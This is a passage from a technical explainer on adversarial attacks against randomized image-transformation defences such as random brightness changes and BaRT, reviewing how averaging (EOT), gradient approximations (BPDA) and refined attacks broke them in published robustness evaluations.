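| Contrast, factor k | k · gᵢ + (1 − k) · (mean of all entries of g) |
| Gamma | γ · xᵢ^(γ−1) · gᵢ |
| Saturation, factor s | s · gᵢ + (1 − s) · wᵢ · (sum of g over the pixel's three colours) |
| Clipping | gᵢ if the value was between 0 and 1 before clipping, otherwise 0 |

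In the saturation row, wᵢ is the weight of colour i in the pixel's grey value. An additive offset doesn't change the gradient g as it passes back, but g can still differ from draw to draw.

A positive factor a does not change the sign of any gradient entry, so it has no effect on a step that uses a single draw. In an average over several draws, it gives the brighter draws more weight. Gamma also weights the draws, but separately for each pixel. At a dark pixel of value 0.05, the factor is 0.1 for γ = 2 and about 2.2 for γ = 0.5, so a draw with γ = 0.5 counts about 22 times as much there. At a black pixel, the factor is infinite for any γ below 1, and a single infinite entry makes the average unusable. The attacker can avoid this by computing the factor as if black pixels had a small positive value.

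Clipping removes a pixel's gradient only in the draws where that pixel is clipped. A pixel at 0.95 exceeds 1 in about 30% of draws when offsets range up to 32/255. In the other 70%, its gradient still shows the attacker which way to change it. A zero gradient is accurate for very small changes but can mislead the attacker about larger ones. With an offset of 0.06, the pixel reaches 1.01 and is clipped to 1, so its gradient is zero. Lowering the original pixel by 0.03 would still change the network's input from 1 to 0.98.

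In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to handle steps like this. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass but replaces the step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For clipping, the approximation can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The same function works for rounding to a limited number of levels, where the true derivative is zero almost everywhere, and they used it against reduced colour depth and JPEG compression. When they used the approximation in the forward pass as well, the attack became many times weaker against one defence they studied and useless against another.

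### Why hue needs a smooth substitute

After adding the random shift to a pixel's hue, a program applies the modulo operation, which discards complete turns of the colour circle, so that 0.95 + 0.10 becomes 0.05. Modulo has slope 1 except at the end of each turn, where it drops from 1 to 0 and has no derivative. Some image software also computes the shift in whole numbers, which blocks the gradient everywhere.

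Hues of 0.999 and 0.001 are almost the same red, so the drop in value between them comes only from where the numbering starts. In the backward pass, the attacker can therefore treat the modulo as having slope 1 everywhere, which amounts to ignoring the discarded turns. They could also represent the hue by the cosine and sine of its angle, which return smoothly to their starting values after a full turn and make the modulo unnecessary.

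Grey and nearly grey pixels can also make the gradient undefined or enormous, because the formula for hue divides by the difference between a pixel's largest and smallest colour values. This difference is zero for grey pixels and tiny for nearly grey ones. The attacker can avoid the problem by adding a small constant to the divisor when computing the gradient.

### Cost and noise

An attack with T steps and n draws per step needs T × n gradient computations. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) use this product to compare attacks fairly in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. The running time can grow more slowly than the product because, as they explain in an appendix, the draws within one step can run in parallel if the attacker's hardware has enough memory. The steps must still run one after another, since each starts where the previous one ended.

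Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that this extra computation does not make the defence more robust, even if an adversarial image takes ten seconds to compute instead of one. An attacker who needs a single image to get past a filter only has to do the computation once.

The number of draws he needs depends on how much the gradient varies between them. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so what counts is how often the sign is right. If an entry has mean m and standard deviation σ across draws, the average of n draws has the right sign with a probability of about

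Φ( |m| · √n / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an entry with a mean of 0.1, this gives the following values.

| Standard deviation across draws | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 62% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

If the gradients vary ten times as much between draws, the attacker needs a hundred times as many draws to get an equally reliable average. But for a linear classifier without clipping, the gradient has the same direction at every brightness offset, so the attacker needs only one draw.

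*Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attackers typically average 10 to 30 draws. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used 10 and reported no significant gain from more. Against the random defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), averaging made the attack no stronger than standard PGD.

More recent results show that ten draws can be too few. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a random defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step, and robust accuracy fell with every increase. Going from 10 draws to 20 lowered it by 1.06 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by 6.34 points at 8/255. Going from 5 draws to 20 lowered it by about 19 points at the larger budgets, so a tester who stopped at 5 would have greatly overrated the defence. The safe procedure is to keep raising the number of draws until robust accuracy stops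 falling.

Even a perfect average may not fit the one draw that the defender uses to classify the image, because the attack optimises for all possible draws. For this reason, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises against one model and uses the result on another. The defences in that study clean each image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many random steps. The averaged gradient had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the gradient for the draw that the defender used. A brightness offset involves far less randomness, so the two gradients should agree much better, and a defender can check this by comparing gradients at several offsets.

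### The first break of a random defence

Xie and colleagues gave the informed attacker only a few fixed resizing and padding patterns, because they thought it impossible to attack all 12,528 at once and doubted that such an attack would converge. In one test, the attacker had a single pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the padding. In another, the attacker had 21 patterns, made from five image sizes and up to five positions, and tried to make the network fail on all of them.

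These are the 2017 accuracy results for Inception-v3, in per cent, on newly drawn patterns. The last column comes from 500 images and the others from 5,000.

| Attack | Unaware attacker | 1 fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| FGSM, 5/255 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

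Knowing one pattern hardly helped the attacker, but knowing 21, less than 0.2% of the total, helped a great deal. Xie and colleagues took the last column as evidence that the defence holds up even against a very strong attack. The column is also a warning, because the network classified only 0.6% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly on the 21 patterns used in the attack, compared with 62.9% on new patterns. The attack had found perturbations that worked on those 21 patterns but did not carry over well to the rest.

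In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the fixed list with new patterns drawn from the defender's distribution at every step, so their attack had no small set to overfit. They tested it on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each image. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported, and every image received its target label. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten of ten draws. Under this strict criterion, an image misclassified on 90% of draws would pass only about 35% of the time, and one misclassified on 99% of draws would pass about 90% of the time.

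The attack used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, according to the appendix by Gao and colleagues. The total of 30,000 draws per image is more than twice the number of possible patterns. Covering every pattern at every step would have taken about 12.5 million gradient computations. This was unnecessary because a perturbation that works on a large random sample also tends to work on the patterns the sample missed.

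Some of the fall from 32.8% to 0.0%, perhaps most of it, could come from the later attack's extra steps rather than from averaging. The 32.8% was measured with FGSM, which takes a single step, at a budget of 10/255. The later attack had a smaller budget but took up to 1,000 steps.

Resizing and padding was one of several random defences that failed in this study. Another was stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Chuan Guo and co-workers had proposed a third set of defences and described the attacker's ignorance of the random choices as particularly crucial. EOT, combined with BPDA where the transformation had no useful gradient, also reduced the accuracy of the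 strongest of these defences to 0%.

### Averaging against random colour changes

Resizing moves pixels, so its failure as a defence does not show that photometric changes fail too. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) provides more relevant evidence. It studies semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture as, say, road or person. It scores predictions by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, given here as a percentage.

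Two of their random transformations change only colours. HSV jitter shifts hue, saturation and value by random amounts of up to 30 units in either direction. Random greyscale replaces the three colour channels with a single mixture of them in random proportions. They also tried JPEG compression and blur at random strengths. The attack was an iterative version of FGSM with a budget of 8/255, aimed at the label that the network considered least likely. The informed attacker averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. Their formula set the number of steps at ten, so the attack took only 100 gradient computations per image.

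| Random transformation | IoU, unaware attacker | IoU, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| HSV jitter | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| Greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 |
| Blur | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 |

The undefended network scored 15.5 under the ordinary attack. HSV jitter more than doubled that score against an attacker unaware of the defence, but its advantage over the undefended network shrank to 0.2 against an attacker who knew about it. Under the informed attack, random greyscale scored below the undefended network, while blur and JPEG compression kept a small advantage.

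The attacker needs to know roughly what type of transformation the defender uses. When he averaged over JPEG compression but the defender used HSV jitter, the score was 39.9, which was worse for him than ignoring the defence. Averaging over random greyscale gave 16.3 against HSV jitter, almost as low as the attack designed for it. A defender might therefore gain something by keeping the type of transformation secret, but would lose that gain once the attacker guessed a similar colour change.

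### Why ordinary PGD is often enough

The 2018 results led many researchers to assume that attacks on random defences need averaging. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 by running attacks without averaging. These attacks still went through the random transformation, but used only one new draw per step.

Their first test used a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They attacked a ResNet-50 network on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 8/255, and allowed each attack 50 gradient computations per image. An attack with ten steps and five draws per step succeeded on 100% of the images, and so did an attack with 50 steps and one draw per step. Both succeeded on 99.0% when they aimed at a particular wrong label.

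They then used the original code to repeat five published attacks that had relied on averaging. Three came from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and two from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

| Defence | Steps × draws, with averaging | Success | Steps, one draw each | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
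| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Xie and colleagues had considered the defence impossible to attack in full, but it failed after 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 30,000 in the 2018 attack. This also answers the question left open by the fall from 32.8% to 0.0%, because it shows that repeated steps through newly drawn patterns were enough without averaging within each step. The last two rows are less striking. The discontinuous network is not random (the original attack averaged over noise to smooth out its jumps), and in the test of statistical detection Gao and colleagues only used fewer draws and more steps, with the same total number of gradient computations.

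They attribute the results to implicit averaging. Successive steps use different draws, so errors in single gradients partly cancel over the course of the attack. For example, the gradient entry with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 has the right sign in only 54% of single draws. If the true gradient stays the same over 1,000 steps, about 540 steps move the pixel the right way and 460 the wrong way, for a net movement of 80 steps in the right direction. This net movement typically varies by about 32 steps, so the pixel ends up on the correct side roughly 99% of the time.

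The step size has to be small for this averaging to work. With α = 0.1/255, a pixel needs 80 net steps in one direction to reach the 8/255 limit. With α = 2/255, it needs only four, so its final position depends mainly on the last few draws. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend taking more steps with a smaller step size. They cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 against random cropping, but left it unchanged against resizing and padding and against activation pruning.

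Averaging does help when the defence is random enough. Gao and colleagues also attacked networks that add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, as in randomized smoothing, a method for proving that a prediction is stable. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, ordinary PGD performed well if it ran for more steps. At 0.5, half of the full pixel range, it fell behind PGD with averaging. For attacks aimed at a particular label, using the same total computation, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8%.

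### A transformation with one random parameter

A random brightness offset is much closer to random rotation than to Gaussian noise, because brightness and rotation each draw one number for the whole image, while noise adds a separate random number to every pixel value. Rotation also rearranges the picture, which should disturb the gradient far more than a moderate change of brightness. If 50 single-draw steps overcame rotations of up to 90 degrees, ordinary PGD that includes the brightness change should overcome offsets of up to 32/255. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested a brightness offset alone, but the results on HSV jitter are consistent with it.

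Random contrast, saturation and gamma also add one random number each per image, so a defence that combines them all with brightness has only a few random parameters. Its gradients may vary more than those of brightness alone, so an attacker can average ten or twenty draws as a precaution, which takes little compute.

If the defence changes only brightness, the attacker doesn't need to sample. Computing the exact average over all 65 offsets at each step of a 100-step attack takes 6,500 gradient computations, about a fifth of what Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used for each image in 2018. A defender can run the same attack before relying on the defence, and compare it with an attack of 6,500 steps that each use one random offset to see whether averaging makes a difference on their own network.

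## Attacking a defence that mixes many random transformations

A defender whose random brightness changes have failed can combine them with many other random changes. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak defences and reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work on attacked ImageNet photographs. In NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team reported that they could defeat each of their 25 transformations every time when it was used alone. They expected the combination to hold because the attacker would need one perturbation that survives all the possible mixtures.

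### How BaRT works and how its designers tested it

For each image, the defender using Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) does the following:

1. Choose up to ten transformations at random.
2. Put them in a random order.
3. Draw a random strength for each one.
4. Apply them one after another and classify the result.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) counts ten groups of transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, colour-space changes, greyscale and denoising. The colour-space group, which is the closest to random brightness, converts the image to a representation such as HSV, adds random amounts to the values, and converts it back.

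The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences as n!/(n − k)! for k transformations chosen from n, which grows quickly. Choosing five of the ten groups gives 30,240 ordered sequences, and using all ten gives 3,628,800, before counting the choices within each group and the random strengths. But a defence with many possible sequences can still be weak. Random resizing and padding had 12,528 patterns, and Gao and colleagues broke it with 200 gradient computations per image.

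Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with PGD, averaging the gradient over up to 40 draws per step. Many of the transformations have no useful gradient, so the team also used BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation. NVIDIA gives these 2019 results for ImageNet, in per cent. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first choice, while top-5 accuracy accepts the correct label anywhere in its top five.

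| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78 | 94 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78 | 94 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| ResNet50 | 76 | 93 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65 | 85 | 16 | 51 |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65 | 85 | 36 | 57 |

The 24-fold gain is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. The gain in top-5 accuracy is only about tenfold. The first ratio is large partly because the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, less than one percentage point better than the same network with ordinary training. BaRT also lowered top-1 accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points.

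Top-1 accuracy under attack more than doubled when the number of transformations rose from five to ten, and clean accuracy did not fall. The extra transformations may have destroyed more of the perturbation while leaving the picture equally recognisable. They may also have made it harder for the attack to find perturbations that would still fool the classifier. The table is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

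The designers presented the amount of computation an attacker needs as a further advantage. Applying several transformations took a few hundred milliseconds per image, while running all their attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers. They compared this to cryptography, where security can rest on an attack requiring too much computation to attempt. But the year of computing time is for their own attacks, and a more efficient attack would take less.

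### Why a mixture gives noisy gradients

With a chain of S transformations, the attacker's gradient has to pass back through all of them:

∇L = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J_Sᵀ · g

Here g is again the gradient at the network's input, and each J is the matrix describing how one transformation's output pixels depend on its input pixels. A brightness offset leaves g unchanged except where pixels are clipped. Other transformations change it more: a blur spreads each entry over neighbouring pixels, greyscale mixes the colour channels, and a crop or flip moves entries to different positions.

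A random flip is enough to show the effect. The linear classifier from the earlier example has weights (3, −2, 2, −2). If its four pixels lie in a row that the defender flips half the time, the gradient of the score with respect to the submitted pixels is as follows.

| Draw | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flipped | 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Flipped | −2 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
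| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With random brightness offsets, every draw would give the values in the top row. With the flip, the attacker can shift the average score by only ε × 1, compared with ε × 9 without it. He also has trouble finding out which way to change each pixel. The entry for pixel 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so by the formula given earlier he needs about 68 draws to get its sign right 95% of the time.

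The smaller average is a real obstacle because it limits how well any single perturbation can work across the draws. The noise only makes a good perturbation harder to find, and an attacker can overcome it with more draws or a better algorithm. Either can produce high robust accuracy, so a defender needs to know which one is causing it.

The random order adds noise to the gradient even when the transformations are all photometric. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.25, and the defender applies gamma with γ = 2 and an offset of 0.125. Applying gamma first multiplies the gradient at that pixel by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, while applying the offset first multiplies it by 2 × 0.375 = 0.75.

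*DRIFT* introduces gradient consensus, a measure of how closely the gradients from two transformations align. It is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from 0 for perpendicular gradients to 1 for parallel ones. Guesmi and Shafique, who propose a rival defence in that paper, argue that BaRT and similar defences fail because their gradients are still too closely aligned. However, squaring removes the sign, so gradients that point in nearly opposite directions also score close to 1. In the flip example, the cosine is −0.95 and the consensus is 0.91, even though a step that hurts the classifier in one draw helps it in the other.

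In the diffusion defences studied in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, gradients from separate draws had a correlation of only about 0.08. The correlation for a mixture of image transformations should fall between that and the correlation for a single brightness offset, depending on how much the transformations rearrange the picture.

### The weak point in the original test

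In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the BaRT evaluation with different gradients. The original code and trained networks were not public, so they rebuilt the defence with help from its designers. They used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on transformed images. Each draw applied ten transformations. They attacked 1,000 images using PGD with EOT, with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255.

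They compared several ways to pass the gradient back through the transformations. One used the learned BPDA networks for most transformations, as in 2019. Another treated every transformation as the identity, as if it returned its input unchanged. A third used the exact gradient wherever one existed and the learned networks elsewhere. They also tested a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, where the attacker can use exact gradients throughout. The results are robust accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

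| Gradient in the backward pass | Nearly full BaRT (26 transformations) | Differentiable only (21 transformations) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned networks (BPDA) | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, learned elsewhere | 25.2 | not needed |
| Exact throughout | not possible | 26.1 |
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |

Nearly full BaRT lost more than half of its apparent robustness when the attacker used gradients that had been available all along. Attacking with the learned networks worked less well than attacking as if the transformations were absent. The non-differentiable transformations also added no visible protection, since accuracy was 25.2% with them and 26.1% without.

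A network can closely imitate a transformation without having a similar gradient, contrary to the reasoning in NVIDIA's account. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Sitawarin and colleagues trained the networks to match the transformed image, so nothing in the training rewarded a correct gradient.

The outputs did not match very closely either. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but an error of 0.01 means a typical difference of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is larger than the attack budget.

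Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several more specific reasons for the failure. Each learned network had five convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters and one with a 3 × 3 filter, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels at most 11 places away. If a crop removes the leftmost 40 columns and stretches the rest, the new left edge shows content from 40 pixels away, which such a network cannot reproduce. The networks had also trained only on untransformed images, while during an attack most of them received images that other transformations had already altered. And because the gradient passes through ten successive transformations, one bad approximation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

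They recommend that random defences use only differentiable transformations, so that a tester can tell whether a defence is robust or the attack just had poor gradients. Brightness, contrast, gamma and saturation have exact gradients, so there is no reason to use learned approximations when evaluating a defence built from them. A high robust accuracy measured with such approximations deserves little trust.

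This experiment shows that the method behind the 36% figure from 2019 can overstate robustness by a factor of two or more. It did not re-measure that figure, which came from the full ImageNet with its 1,000 categories. The 25% that remained could also be too high, since the attack took only 40 steps.

### Tuning the defence before attacking it

BaRT might have failed because its transformations and their strengths were poorly chosen, so Sitawarin and colleagues next built the strongest mixture they could find. They started with 33 transformations, smoothing some so that all were differentiable. They then tuned the strength of each one, or how often it was applied, with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. For each trial they trained a network, attacked it with a fast version of their attack, and recorded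 its robust accuracy. A search took up to 160 trials and about two days on two graphics processors.

The final Imagenette defence used 14 of the 18 transformations described earlier in each draw. Its clean accuracy was 89.0%. PGD with plain EOT, at a budget of 16/255, reduced accuracy only to 70.8%. The new attack reduced it to 6.3%, so an evaluation using only plain EOT would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

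### How the stronger attack works

Each step of the attack runs as follows:

1. Choose one set of transformations and one order for the whole step.
2. Draw n sets of random strengths and apply them to n copies of the current image.
3. Run the copies through the network and average their logits.
4. Compute how far the highest wrong logit exceeds the correct one, and the gradient of this margin, giving less weight to certain paths through the network.
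5. Take the sign of the gradient and add it to several running totals that forget the past at different rates.
6. Move the image in the average direction of the totals, and return it to the budget.

Plain EOT computes the cross-entropy loss separately for each draw and averages the losses, which gives the draws very unequal influence. Suppose there are two labels and two draws, and the correct label's logit leads by 4 in one draw and trails by 4 in the other. Cross-entropy weights each draw's gradient by the probability given to the wrong label. That probability is 0.018 in the draw where the attack still fails and 0.982 in the draw where it already succeeds, so the second draw counts about 55 times as much.

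The new attack averages the logits and then takes the margin, so both draws count equally. The defender averages probabilities instead, but the attack does not need to copy that rule, because the attacker can optimise any quantity that leads to a good perturbation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks based on average logits were consistently the strongest and that their gradients varied less between draws.

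The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent on the tuned defence, with ten draws per step and no aggregated momentum.

| Loss | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy averaged over draws (plain EOT) | 82.3 | 73.4 | 71.7 |
| Cross-entropy on average probabilities | 82.4 | 71.1 | 65.1 |
| Margin on average logits | 80.7 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| Margin on average logits, with reweighted gradients | 80.1 | 63.8 | 51.7 |

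Accuracy under plain EOT seems to level off near 72%. With 200 steps, raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 left it at about 75%, while accuracy under the margin attack fell from 70.7% to 62.5%. Raising the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, as recommended earlier, is therefore a necessary check but not a sufficient one, because accuracy can stop falling when the attack has reached its own limit.

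**Skip connections.** Each block of a ResNet computes a correction F(h) to its input h and outputs h + F(h). The path that carries h forward unchanged is the skip connection. In the backward pass, the gradient is the sum of a part that goes through the skip connection and a part that goes through F. The attack multiplies the second part by 0.5 in every block, so the gradient along a path that goes through F in ten blocks shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size.

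This technique, called the skip gradient method, makes the gradient less accurate for the current draws but more useful for others. It was developed for transfer attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues use it because a random defence acts like a collection of networks that share parameters but receive differently transformed inputs, and the perturbation has to transfer from the draws used in the attack to new ones.

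Three other transfer techniques left accuracy higher after 800 steps than the margin loss alone did: a form of momentum, a backward pass that ignores the network's non-linear units, and aiming for one particular wrong label. The skip gradient method was the only transfer technique that helped at every setting, but it works only on networks with skip connections.

**Aggregated momentum.** An attack with momentum keeps a running total v of past gradient signs and moves along it:

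v ← μ · v + sign(ĝ)

With μ = 0.9, roughly the last ten steps make up most of the total, and with μ = 0.99, roughly the last hundred do. Weighting the steps this way is a deliberate form of the implicit averaging that Gao and colleagues found in ordinary PGD.

The best μ depended on the dataset and on the number and type of transformations. To avoid searching for it each time, Sitawarin and colleagues used AggMo, an algorithm that keeps several totals with different values of μ and moves along their average. They used six totals, but four or more gave about the same result.

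BaRT redraws the order of the transformations for every copy of the image. The attack uses one order for all copies within a step, and redraws only the strengths and which transformations apply. This makes the gradient less noisy but biased, because it represents one order instead of all of them. It also saves time, because the copies can go through each transformation together.

This change alone reduced accuracy under EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, while the variance of the gradient signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. Even this small fall means that roughly half as many draws are needed for a reliable sign. An entry that is always either +1 or −1 has variance 1 − m², where m is its mean, so the average of m² doubled from about 0.03 to about 0.06.

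The order also complicates the comparison between losses, because plain EOT was the only attack in the study that redrew it for every copy. Part of plain EOT's disadvantage in the table above therefore probably comes from the order rather than the loss. The other three attacks fixed the order, and among them the margin loss still did clearly better than cross-entropy on average probabilities.

### What each part contributes

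The 2022 results on the tuned Imagenette defence show how much a tester could miss by leaving something out.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0 |
| Plain EOT | 70.8 |
| EOT with a fixed order in each step | 51.4 |
| Margin loss and skip gradient method, no momentum | 51 |
| Aggregated momentum, without the new loss | 23 |
| Full attack | 6.3 |

Momentum made the largest difference. Adding it to the margin loss and the skip gradient method lowered accuracy from 51% to 6.3%. Without the margin loss, momentum still lowered accuracy to 23%, but more slowly.

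The 70.8% therefore came mostly from noise. For nearly all the images, there were perturbations within the budget that fooled the network in most draws, but plain EOT failed to find them. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks designed for networks without randomness, did even worse.

Mixing transformations does increase the computation an attack needs. The new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off, and Sitawarin and colleagues advise using at least a few thousand. With ten draws per step, 1,000 steps take 10,000 gradient computations per image, 50 times as many as ordinary PGD needed against resizing and padding.

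*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which appeared a few months later, still describes BaRT as one of the few defences that remain robust against attacks tailored to them. This was defensible in a narrow sense, because the attack that reached 6.3% was aimed at a mixture of differentiable transformations, and the lowest figure in the 2022 study for a nearly complete BaRT is 25.2%. But the non-differentiable transformations had given no measurable benefit in that test, so it is hard to believe they would save the original design from a stronger attack.

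Mixing many transformations may not stop even simpler attacks. In 2024, Liu, DiValentin and colleagues, in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*, implemented 33 transformations, including all of BaRT's, and used them to detect adversarial images. Their system flagged an image if transforming it substantially changed the network's output. On PGD images made for an undefended Inception v3, 32% of the combinations of transformations detected fewer than half of the images, and 9% detected none. Some of the poor combinations contained five or more transformations. Detection is a different task from correct classification, but an adversarial image that keeps its wrong label after being transformed would defeat both kinds of defence.

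### Results for colour changes alone

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained and attacked defences that used only one group of transformations at a time. The attack used the margin loss and the skip gradient method, with Adam instead of aggregated momentum, and ran for 200 steps with 20 draws per step. These are the 2022 results on Imagenette, again with a budget of 16/255.

| Group | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
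|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.9 | 8.4 |
| Lossy compression | 83.6 | 3.6 |
| Geometric changes | 88.4 | 0.8 |
| Colour-space changes | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| Edge detection | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Stylisation | 98.3 | 0.0 |

The stylisation group is the closest to random brightness changes. It contains colour jitter (a joint random change of brightness, contrast and saturation), random gamma, sharpening, and solarising, which inverts the brighter pixel values. The colour-space group adds random amounts to the image in HSV and three other colour representations, and mixes the colour channels into full or partial greyscale in random proportions. Both groups failed as defences on every attacked image.

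Neither group is random brightness alone. Still, a brightness offset is much simpler than either mixture, and its gradients should vary less between draws, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. The budget was twice the usual 8/255, and some images might survive at a smaller one. The undefended network also scored 0.0% in the same study, so any protection from these colour changes was too small to detect at the budget used.

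All four groups with clean accuracy above 90% had a robust accuracy of zero, and the three that kept some robustness had the lowest clean accuracy. Random colour changes hardly alter the network's scores, which makes them seem attractive to a defender. For the same reason, they usually don't reduce the effect of the attacker's perturbation either.

Sitawarin and colleagues warn against concluding much from the ranking of the groups, and expect the remaining accuracies to fall to zero with more attack steps. Accuracy was higher for noise (8.4%) than for the full mixture (6.3%), but this does not mean that mixing makes a defence worse, because the mixture was tested with a stronger attack.

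Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in colour changes when they tested detection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Reduced colour depth and random changes in two colour spaces, LAB and YUV, were among the four weakest transformations against both FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. Combining weak transformations did not help much. Reduced colour depth detected an average of 30% of FGSM images when combined with a LAB change and 39% with a YUV change. A median filter combined with one of the study's other strong denoising methods detected between 95% and 100%. These attacks did not take the defence into account, so the high detection rates are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. The colour changes, however, were weak even against these easier attacks.

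### CIFAR-10 and adversarial training

The mixture did much better on CIFAR-10, where Sitawarin and colleagues used a budget of 8/255. Plain EOT left 33.8% accuracy, and their full attack lowered it only to 29.9%, so noisy gradients probably explain less of the remaining accuracy than they did on Imagenette.

They also combined the random defence with adversarial training, using their own attack to generate the training images. The table compares both versions with fixed networks, which use no randomness. One fixed network was trained with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, and another with TRADES, a 2019 variant that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. All figures are percentages.

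| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, no randomness | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| TRADES, no randomness | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |
| Random mixture | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Random mixture with adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the random mixture lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, about as much as adversarial training did, and gave less robustness. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, applying more transformations per draw generally raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. The mixture's better result on CIFAR-10 may therefore come partly from stronger distortion relative to image size, as well as from the smaller attack budget.

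Adversarial training raised the mixture's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 11 points, to just below that of the fixed networks. On Imagenette it added only 2.3 points. The large gain mentioned in the abstract of Sitawarin and colleagues' paper applies only to CIFAR-10.

The noise that hinders an attacker also hinders a defender who trains on attacked images. A fixed network usually needs about ten attack steps per training image. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50, but even the margin loss with the skip gradient method lowered the tuned Imagenette defence's accuracy only from 89% to 80% in that many steps. Most training images were hardly adversarial, so the network learned to resist a weak attack. An attack of 1,000 steps might produce a robust network, but with ten draws per step it would need 10,000 gradient computations every time the network trained on an image, which they judged too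 much computation to try.

The random mixture also takes more compute to classify an image than a network trained with TRADES, because it runs the network 20 times instead of once. On Imagenette, the TRADES network had nearly the same clean accuracy as the mixture and about five times its robust accuracy.

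## Why training a model to tolerate brightness changes weakens the defence

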